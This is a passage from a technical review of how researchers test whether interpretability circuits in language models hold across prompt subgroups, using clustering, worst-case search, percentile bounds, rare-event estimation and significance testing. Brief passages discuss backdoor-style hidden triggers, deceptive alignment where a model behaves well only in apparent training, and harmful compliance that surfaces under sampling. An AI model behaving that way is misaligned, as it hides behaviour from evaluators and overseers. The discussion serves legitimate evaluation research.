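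The circuits' connections are less informative than their scores. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlap by only 0.58, so most of these differences are small. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the computations differ, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that several circuits with little in common can support the same task.

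### Clustering prompts before looking for a circuit

The transfer tests rely on someone thinking of the variants. Data-driven Circuit Discovery, the method that Rai and colleagues propose, instead sorts the prompts by how the model processes them, then looks for a circuit in each group. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every connection on each prompt separately. This gives each prompt an attribution vector, a list of 32,491 numbers for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.
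2. Binarise the vector. Ignoring signs, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total importance. Mark these 1 and all others 0.
3. Compress the ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts vary most.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means.
5. Run an ordinary discovery method on each cluster, which gives one circuit per cluster.

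As an example of the second step, suppose a prompt's five connections have importances of 60, 30, −9.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their absolute values sum to 100, and the first three account for 99.5, so the prompt is represented as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. This stops a few very strong connections from dominating the comparison. It also discards the signs, so a connection that helps on one prompt and hurts on another looks the same on both. Rai and colleagues report similar results without binarisation.

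This method looks for prompts that the model handles alike, whether or not an existing circuit explains them well. Unlike slice discovery, it doesn't use the circuit's error. A researcher who already has a circuit could still score it on each cluster and look for a faithfulness gap.

The method can also separate prompts by name order, a difference that a search based on meaning could easily miss. On GPT-2 small, it put most ABBA prompts in one cluster and most BABA prompts in another, but on Qwen and Llama, the two orders shared a cluster.

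### Clusters compared with random groups

Circuits found on different parts of any dataset will differ somewhat, so as a control, Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes as the clusters. On mixtures of different tasks, the method clearly beat this control. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The circuits for GPT-2 scored well on their own task and mostly near zero on the other, while circuits from random groups worked on both.

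Within a task, the method worked well only on the clearest cases. For the seven pairs that don't transfer in either direction, it always put the two variants in different clusters. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits separated the variants less clearly. Different circuits covered different variants in four of the seven cases, and a fifth showed a weaker form of this pattern, but random groups also produced a visible boundary in two of the seven.

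On the remaining pairs, which transfer one way or both ways, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. This is a serious limitation because one-way transfer was by far the most common outcome, and a circuit can fail badly in the direction that doesn't transfer, as in the drop from the first box to the eighth. The clusters for Qwen isolated both of those positions but mixed up the six in the middle.

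In these tests, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the number of variants in the data, which someone looking for hidden subgroups wouldn't know. When they used a standard statistical rule to choose the number instead, they typically got 10 clusters for data with two or three variants, with each variant scattered across several clusters. Using more circuits can also make the results look better than they are. If researchers score each prompt with whichever circuit suits it best, adding a circuit can raise the score but never lower it.

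As with any other discovered group, a person still has to work out what the prompts in a cluster have in common. Until then, it is unclear which circuit applies to a new prompt, a problem Rai and colleagues leave open. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, which seems right given how the method performed on the less obvious pairs.

### Templates that use different circuits

For each of three tasks, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts written from many templates and identified a circuit for each prompt individually. Prompts from the same template mostly had similar circuits, and different templates activated different circuits. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups.

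An intervention based on a circuit from one template can backfire on another, which matters to anyone who wants to use circuits to control a model. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for one verb prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", and used it on another, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gives verbs of the correct grammatical number a lead of 0.12 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit gives them a lead of 0.07. With the circuit from the senators prompt, the lead was −0.22, so the model favoured verbs of the wrong number. The two circuits had 712 and 754 connections and an overlap of 0.13. This is a single pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

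Wu and colleagues also tested whether training a model to use fewer weights might force it to reuse one circuit for every template. They used the models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which were trained with most of their weights forced to zero, on a task of closing quotation marks in program code. Circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.31 in a sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights and by 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance. Making the models even sparser increased the overlap between templates, but it increased the overlap between unrelated tasks by a comparable amount, so the models may just have been packing more functions into the same parts.

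### Prompt families

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a different method called ACC++. It starts from the components that directly raise the correct answer's logit and works backwards. At each attention head, it looks for a small set of incoming signals without which the head would stop attending to a particular word, then traces those signals to the components that sent them. The resulting circuit is specific to one prompt and records both which connections matter and what passes along each one.

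They applied it to 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and clustered the resulting circuits by overlap. They found no single IOI circuit in any of the three models they studied, and the groupings differed between models:

| Model | What the circuits group by |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order, in two clearly separate families |
| Pythia-160M | Wording, in many smaller families |
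| Gemma 2 2B | Neither one clearly |

A label that separates the circuits in one model may not separate them in another, even when the models are as similar in size and design as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. To represent each family, Franco and colleagues chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the rest.

The GPT-2 representatives show how one component can take part in two computations. In both families, the same attention head copies the right name to the output. In BABA prompts, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name is the second of the pair. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head responds to that signal. In ABBA prompts, the right name comes first, so the head relies instead on more general cues about repeated structure. Franco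 and colleagues call such labels suggestive because they come from a language model's judgement.

This detail may explain an apparent conflict with the transfer tests. Rai and colleagues found that the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59, although neither circuit should work on the other's prompts if GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for the two name orders. Only the ABBA circuit did much worse on the other's prompts, scoring 0.52 on BABA prompts compared with the BABA circuit's 0.85. Their circuits list connections but not the signals that travel along them. A connection can carry one signal for BABA prompts and another for ABBA prompts, so the same circuit can work for both even if the model processes them differently. Franco and colleagues likewise found that the families were most distinct when they compared signals, and less distinct when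 they compared only components or connections.

In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits only for prompts that the model answered correctly, so these families don't cover the model's mistakes. The 26-head IOI circuit also fails to reproduce most of those mistakes.

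### Explaining templates or giving up on tasks

Both groups of researchers agree that a model's circuit depends on the template, but they draw different conclusions. Franco and colleagues want to change what a circuit is supposed to explain. Researchers would trace circuits for individual prompts instead of one circuit for IOI, and describe each family by its representative. Each claim would be narrower, but researchers would still have only a few to make.

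Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways and no study can cover all the templates. They add that no one can reliably predict what changing a known circuit will do on an unfamiliar template. They also regard the use of several circuits as a shortcoming of the models. People can solve every IOI prompt with one simple rule, so a model that uses several circuits has learned redundant methods.

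Their argument is incomplete because an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. The 15 wordings and two name orders gave only two families in GPT-2 small, and the verb templates also fell into two groups. If new templates keep falling into known families, a short list of circuits could cover a task well enough.

But other results support the more pessimistic view. Pythia-160M had many families, and Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, had no clean ones. In Gemma, the circuits for two prompts from the same template were hardly more alike than those for two random prompts, so we would learn little about such a group from a representative circuit.

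The narrowest approach is to find a separate circuit for each input. *Query Circuits* reports that a circuit with 1.3% of a model's connections can recover about 60% of the model's performance on a question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Because such a circuit covers only one prompt, it can't merge the mechanisms of different prompts. But it also makes no prediction about any other input, so it can't support a claim about how the model behaves in general.

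Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task instead as the set of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao similarly argue for circuits that each describe one mechanism. Both proposals base an explanation's scope on something researchers can measure, but they make it harder to tell whether a new prompt falls within that scope. For GPT-2 small, researchers can check the order of the names, but for Gemma they might have to trace the new prompt's circuit first, in which case the general explanation would save them little work.

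A direct test would find the families using ten of the 15 wordings, then trace circuits for the other five. If the new circuits fit the existing families, and the representatives match the model's output on the new prompts, the narrower approach is workable for that model. If each new wording produces a new family, Wu and colleagues are probably right about that task.

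## Searching for the worst inputs and knowing how many to sample

A simpler check than clustering prompts by meaning or mechanism is to score many inputs, sort them by score and read the worst ones. If they share a property, the researcher has a candidate subgroup to test on new inputs. But a list of worst inputs can be misleading, and a random sample may miss the relevant subgroup entirely.

### Adversarial circuit evaluation

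In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso ran this check on the published IOI, Docstring and greater-than circuits. The greater-than task is to complete sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, using resample ablation with values from the corrupted one. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, and reported high percentiles and the maximum as well as the mean.

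| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model gives one name a probability of 100%, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million.

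The next step is to read the worst cases. In the worst IOI pair, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model correctly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them". In the pair's corrupted prompt, Daniel gives a drink to two other people, so "them" would be a sensible ending there.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI pairs involved romantic objects. Six of the ten worst mention a kiss or a necklace, although the test data has eight possible objects. But four of those six pairs use the same sentence, about Justin giving Erica a kiss, with different corrupted prompts, so they are weaker evidence than six different sentences would be. The ten pairs contain only six different sentences, and three of those are about basketballs.

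They also grouped all the pairs by object, which is a better test. At the 99.9th percentile and above, kisses and necklaces had especially high divergences, though the circuit also did badly on some other combinations of object and place. They hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic. The data has only eight objects, so the circuit could be just as bad on many objects that nobody has tried.

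For Docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", which did not appear in the ordinary prompt.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its first choice matched the model's. These pairs combine a late year, such as 1694, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01. Only five numbers can follow 94, but almost any can follow 01, so the two prompts call for very different outputs, and any leak from the corrupted prompt has its largest effect on these pairs.

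### Do the mixed pairs cause the failures?

Earlier tests of these circuits used closely matched pairs of ordinary and corrupted prompts. The two prompts in an IOI pair, for instance, had the same place and object and differed only in the names. When any prompt can be paired with any other, components outside the circuit may receive information about a garden and a drink while the sentence is about a house and a basketball. Such conflicts never arise in normal use, so the test itself may cause some of the failures.

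Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free mixing on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI makes no use of the place or the object. If the explanation is complete, changing them outside the circuit should make no difference. They also repeated the test on a million matched pairs:

| Circuit | Mean, mixed | Mean, matched | Maximum, mixed | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 0.59 | 14.64 | 8.83 |
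| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 | 12.07 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 | 5.31 | 0.60 |

Matching reduces the IOI mean by almost 90%, so the objection is correct that most of the typical divergence came from the mixing. But matching reduces the maximum by only 40%, and the worst matched pair is 15 times the mean, compared with about three times before matching.

The type of failure also changes. In each of the ten worst matched IOI pairs they list, the circuit ranks the giver first, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent. The ten sentences are all different, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace, whereas we would expect only two or three if the object made no difference. This supports the romantic pattern better than the original list does.

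Later work makes such failures harder to interpret. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that average faithfulness sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one, even when the ablation used replacement values from other prompts. How often this happened depended on the ablation, so a list of worst inputs is specific to the ablation that produced it.

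A failure on a subgroup doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism there. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite the adversarial results as evidence that the IOI circuit fails on harmless inputs, then ask whether models process rare and common words differently. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's words, probably because a model has several interchangeable routes and the search keeps only some of them. The IOI circuit could fail on romantic prompts because it is missing such a route, even if the model uses the same mechanism there. Extracting a new circuit from romantic prompts and testing whether it and the original work on each other's prompts would help decide between these explanations.

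Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn about the common shortcut of keeping every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, even those the circuit search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Using this shortcut when searching for inputs where the circuit fails could therefore miss many of them.

### How many samples a percentile needs

A sample's 99th percentile is only an estimate of the true one, and a researcher who wants to rely on it needs to know how far off it could be. The simplest case uses only the largest score in the sample. By definition, a random input scores below the true 95th percentile with a probability of 0.95. The chance that n independent inputs all score below it is therefore

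0.95ⁿ

The probability that 59 independent samples all score below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or about 0.048, so the largest observed score is above that percentile with a probability of just over 95%. The same calculation gives 299 samples for the 99th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th. The number needed is roughly 3 / (1 − p) for a percentile p written as a fraction.

The largest score is often a loose bound, because a single freak input can set it. With more samples, a researcher can use a lower score, say the k-th smallest. This is at or above the true percentile as long as fewer than k of the samples fall below that percentile. Each sample does so independently with probability p, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, and

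probability that the bound holds = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso set k to (p + ε)n, rounded up, where ε is a safety margin. These are three rows from their table, with a last column that works out which score to report:

| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Margin ε | Independent samples needed | Score to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | Largest |
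| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |

The samples have to be independent, and the million mixed pairs are not, because they reuse the same 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 corrupted prompts. If one prompt is unusually hard for the circuit, it produces 1,000 bad pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting the million pairs as 1,000 samples, though they consider this too cautious. With 1,000 samples, their bound on the 99th percentile holds with 93% confidence at a margin of 0.005.

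The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If a generator uses a fixed list of eight objects and a bicycle isn't one of them, it will never produce a prompt about a bicycle, however many samples are drawn.

### Groups too rare for the sample

If a group has prevalence g, the chance that at least one member appears among n random inputs is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

| Prevalence | Chance of at least one in 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
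|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3 million |

A group that makes up one input in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Even if it appears, one example is not enough to reveal a pattern. A researcher would need about 92,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least five members of the group.

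A bound on the 99th percentile leaves out 1% of inputs, so it doesn't help with a subgroup that makes up only 0.01% of all inputs. More samples make the bound more certain, but only a bound on a higher percentile leaves out fewer inputs.

The extreme case is a model that behaves normally until a rare trigger appears in its input. A circuit found on ordinary prompts would probably leave out whatever detects the trigger, and it would match the model on every test input without the trigger. If the trigger were a particular five-token string from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random five-token string would match it about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts. No feasible random sample would include it, so a perfect score would be no evidence about the triggered behaviour.

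*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses a version of this problem called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when its input suggests that it is still in training. The paper suggests testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in real use, then estimating how often a catastrophic output would occur. This estimate would require a better method than plain random sampling.

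### Generating the suspicious inputs

The most direct replacement is to write inputs that belong to the suspected group. Someone who suspects that the circuit fails on romantic objects can generate 1,000 IOI prompts about kisses, love letters and engagement rings and score the circuit on them. Every prompt belongs to the group, so it no longer matters how rare the group is. However, this method only tests groups that somebody already suspects.

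Optimisation can help find suspect inputs by changing an input step by step to make the score worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by changing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck.

Small rewrites keep the search close to realistic text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active sparse autoencoder latents before and after, using the same overlap ratio that Rai and colleagues used for connections. For GPT-2, replacing a single word reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, so more than half of the 20 latents changed. Some of this may reflect real changes in the model, because its predicted next word also changed for 21% of these rewrites.

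A search like this shows only that the score can get at least this bad. To rule out anything worse, Ladner and Althoff use formal verification, which computes a bound that holds for every point in a region of activations. The region around a sentence covers the synonyms of its words. For a GPT-2 autoencoder they had retrained to be easier to verify, they could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 latents that the latent would always survive.

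*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same idea to circuits. It looks for a circuit C whose output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model G's output:

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen examples

This is a much stronger claim than a percentile bound, because it allows no exceptions inside the region. But the region surrounds examples that the researcher already has, so a hidden subgroup elsewhere is still unchecked.

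### Importance sampling

Targeted inputs show how badly an explanation fails on a group but not how much this matters overall. Importance sampling recovers the overall rate. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution p:

estimated failure rate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the explanation fails on input x and 0 otherwise. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 mentions a kiss, and a generator raises this to one in two without changing anything else. Each kiss prompt then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the circuit fails on 300 of 500 kiss prompts and on none of 500 others, the estimated failure rate is 300 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 6 in 100,000. Among 1,000 ordinary prompts, we would expect to see 0.06 failures.

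The difficult part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Methods that used gradients to find promising inputs did best. Activation extrapolation did worse than these but better than random sampling. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n inputs provide n² artificial samples.

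Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. The codes behave like random numbers, so estimating the probability of a particular code is easy, even though searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. A well-hidden trigger might be similar, in which case an estimate could indicate that a behaviour exists without showing which inputs cause it.

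Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared both approaches on the same test and got less favourable results. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and so gave an estimate of zero, while activation extrapolation overestimated the probability. Their own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. They recommend choosing a method by how harmful its errors would be, and someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the one that overestimates.

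We could apply any of these methods to a circuit by defining the rare event as the circuit and the model choosing different answers. Each test would require running both. The evidence for these methods so far comes from very small models and single tokens.

With larger models, a failure can also be rare among the responses to a single prompt, because the same prompt can produce different responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request. They estimated the probability of compliance for each request by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and reweighting the results, which took 10 to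 20 times fewer samples than using the original model. Harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on one phrasing may be badly wrong for another.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare outcome without a second model. The method pauses many responses partway through, copies those whose activations suggest that the rare outcome is likely, and drops some of the others. Each original's probability is split among its copies, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the activations predict the outcome poorly, though it becomes less precise.

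### Extrapolating from the tail

The last option is to sample at random and predict the scores of rarer inputs from the worst scores observed. Jones and colleagues did this for the probability that a prompt elicits a harmful response. They transformed the probabilities so that the highest ones lay close to a line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, then fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

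We can try a simple version on the matched IOI scores. The 99th percentile was 2.49 and the 99.9th was 3.85, so the score rose by 1.36 as prompts became ten times rarer. Continuing at that rate gives 5.21 for the 99.99th percentile and about 7.9 for the worst of a million prompts. The actual figures were 5.34 and 8.83. Both estimates were slightly too optimistic, but they were far closer than the mean of 0.59.

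The line describes only the kinds of input that are in the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low if the sample is missing a rare, high-risk kind. In one experiment, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 had only about a 13% chance of including one. The forecast also underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word on real user prompts marked as toxic, for all eleven models tested.

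Their solution is to fine-tune the model until its worst scores follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the experiment with the attacks. This could make a model safer to deploy, but it is less useful for explaining the original model, because fine-tuning changes the model.

The IOI forecast probably worked because all million pairs came from one generator that used the same short lists of names, places and objects. The forecast would have been the same even if the circuit failed completely on sentences about things outside those lists, such as bicycles.

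## Deciding whether a gap between subgroups is real

Sorting, clustering and searching all produce groups on which an explanation seems to fail. Some of these gaps come from chance or from the way researchers measured them. These are the main ways a gap can mislead, with a test for each:

| How a gap can mislead | Test |
|---|---|
| The group is small, so its score is imprecise | Calculate a confidence interval |
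| A few of many groups look bad by chance | Correct for the number of comparisons |
| Researchers picked the group because it scored badly | Score new inputs from the group |
| The score depends on the choice of test prompts | Measure a noise floor by resampling |
| The search returns a different circuit each time | Repeat the search within one group |
| Two groups' circuits look different but do the same job | Score each circuit on the other group |
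| The ablation disturbs the model more on one group | Repeat with another ablation |

A group may also just contain more close decisions, which researchers can check by comparing prompts with equal margins.

### Small groups and repeated comparisons

Suppose a circuit agrees with its model on 90% of all prompts but on only 24 of the 30 prompts in one group, or 80%. The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n inputs:

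(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The confidence interval for the subgroup's agreement runs from about 63% to 90%, so the gap from 90% agreement could be 27 points or almost nothing. If the subgroup had 300 prompts and the circuit agreed on 240 of them, the interval would be 75% to 84%, which excludes 90%. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 80% agreement requires about 200 prompts in each group. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% requires nearly 700 per group.

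Comparing many groups causes a second problem. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real gap. Over 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it misses many real gaps when there are many groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

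k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts the first k gaps. When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted gaps to 5% or less. For example, suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four gaps count as real. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three and Bonferroni only one.

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The researcher shuffles the scores among the prompts many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If a program searched for the group, it has to repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset, so that the real group is compared with the worst groups the search finds by chance.

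Bayat Makou and colleagues combined the two methods to test whether circuits are more accurate on words from the frequency band they were found on. The task was to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun. For each of five Pythia models, they had three samples of prompts and three circuits per sample, one for each frequency band. Three band labels can be assigned to three circuits in six ways, so three samples give 6³ = 216 relabelings. In Pythia-410M, circuits were 1.9 points more accurate on their own band, and no relabeling gave a larger advantage, so the p-value was 1/216, or 0.005. Correcting for the five models raised it to 0.023, which is still significant. In Pythia-70M, the advantage was 1.8 points and the corrected p-value was 0.069. This implies an uncorrected value of about 0.028, which would have been significant if it had been the only test.

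A plausible explanation can also be spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative.

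### Confirming a gap on new inputs

A group picked for its bad score will usually look better on new data, because part of the bad score was bad luck. Suppose a circuit's true agreement is 90% in every one of 20 groups, and each group has 30 test prompts. There is a 78% chance that the worst group will score 80% or lower. On 30 new prompts, that group would score 90% on average.

Researchers should use one set of inputs to find the group and another to measure the gap. Reusing the first set makes even a real gap look too large. They should also make any other choice that could favour a group without using the second set. In their main experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues used prompts with a natural mix of common and rare words to choose a threshold for how many connections to keep. They applied that threshold unchanged to every frequency band and reported accuracy on prompts they had used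 for neither the search nor the threshold.

Researchers can also cheat by accident if they check the results repeatedly. If they keep adding prompts until the gap becomes significant, an ordinary 95% interval no longer guarantees 95% coverage. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes intervals that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops. They are meant for studies that examine many candidate explanations and refine them along the way.

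### Noise floors

Faithfulness is often a ratio of averages, which has no simple interval formula. The bootstrap estimates its variability by drawing new test sets from the existing one, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses it to decide whether a circuit found on one prompt variant fails on another:

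1. Draw two resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts.
2. Compute the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each, and record the absolute difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor.

A transfer counts as failed only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. Across 49 variants, the median floor was 5.6 points, but floors ranged from 1.3 on an arithmetic variant to 21.9 on a variant of the task about the contents of boxes. A 10-point gap would therefore be convincing on some tasks but within the floor on others.

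In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for questions about the fourth box fell short by 30.1 points on questions about the eighth, and the circuit for the eighth fell short by 5.9 points on questions about the fourth. Both shortfalls exceed the floor of 5.3 points for this pair, so both count as failures, though the second only barely. Rai and colleagues applied the same rule to 272 transfers, so a few of the mildest failures may be due to chance.

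This noise floor measures only the variation that comes from the choice of test prompts. The circuit stays fixed, so the noise floor leaves out how much the circuit would change if the researchers searched for it again on different prompts.

### Treating a circuit as an estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this second kind of variation. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average height calculated from a few hundred people, and argue that researchers should report how uncertain the estimate is.

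The variation starts with single connections, whose importance differs from prompt to prompt. Researchers can calculate a connection's importance on one prompt exactly by ablating it and measuring the change in output. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this score across prompts was often about half its average. For scores from EAP, a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

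Circuit searches average each connection's scores over many prompts and apply a cutoff, so a small fluctuation in the averages can change which circuit they find. Suppose two connections have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If the two scores vary independently, the weaker connection will have the higher average in about 36% of samples of 100 prompts.

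Méloux and colleagues repeated the search many times on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement as the tasks. They measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, using the same ratio as Rai and colleagues, and how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the model's |
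|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from a broader generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than paraphrasing them does, which seems odd. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The averages for resampling and paraphrasing also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

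Researchers' choices about how to combine scores across prompts, which values to use for ablation and how strongly to corrupt the input added more variation. On the greater-than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, changing two settings replaced a circuit of 28 connections with one of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, far below the maximum of 0.36 for circuits of those sizes. Yet the two circuits were almost equally faithful, as their answers differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of prompts.

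Some of this instability may come from studying poor circuits. For IOI in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Larger circuits that do the task well might be more stable. Méloux and colleagues also tested only EAP and related methods, and their overlap measure weights all connections equally, regardless of importance.

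They suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples, but stress that this threshold is tentative. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead records how often each connection appears across a range of settings, to separate a stable core from connections that depend on the researcher's choices.

For subgroups, the overlap between two groups' circuits means little until we know the overlap between two circuits from the same group. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) turns this into a ratio. It treats the dissimilarity between circuits from two samples of the same data as noise, and subtracts it from the dissimilarity between circuits from different kinds of data:

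signal-to-noise ratio = (dissimilarity between groups − dissimilarity within a group) / dissimilarity within a group

A ratio far above 1 suggests a real difference in structure. We can roughly calculate this ratio for the circuits of Rai and colleagues, using one minus the overlap as the dissimilarity. Circuits from two halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58, so the noise is 0.42. For pairs of variants where each circuit failed on the other variant, the median overlap was 0.45, which is a dissimilarity of 0.55. Subtracting the noise leaves a signal of 0.13, so the ratio is only 0.13 / 0.42, or about 0.3.

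### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues show how two groups can have measurably different circuits and still use the same computation, which they call "phantom specialization". In their copying task, a prompt has six words, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the sixth word. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the researchers matched these bands for word length. A fifth condition mixes the bands in proportion to how common the words are. They searched for circuits three times per condition on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

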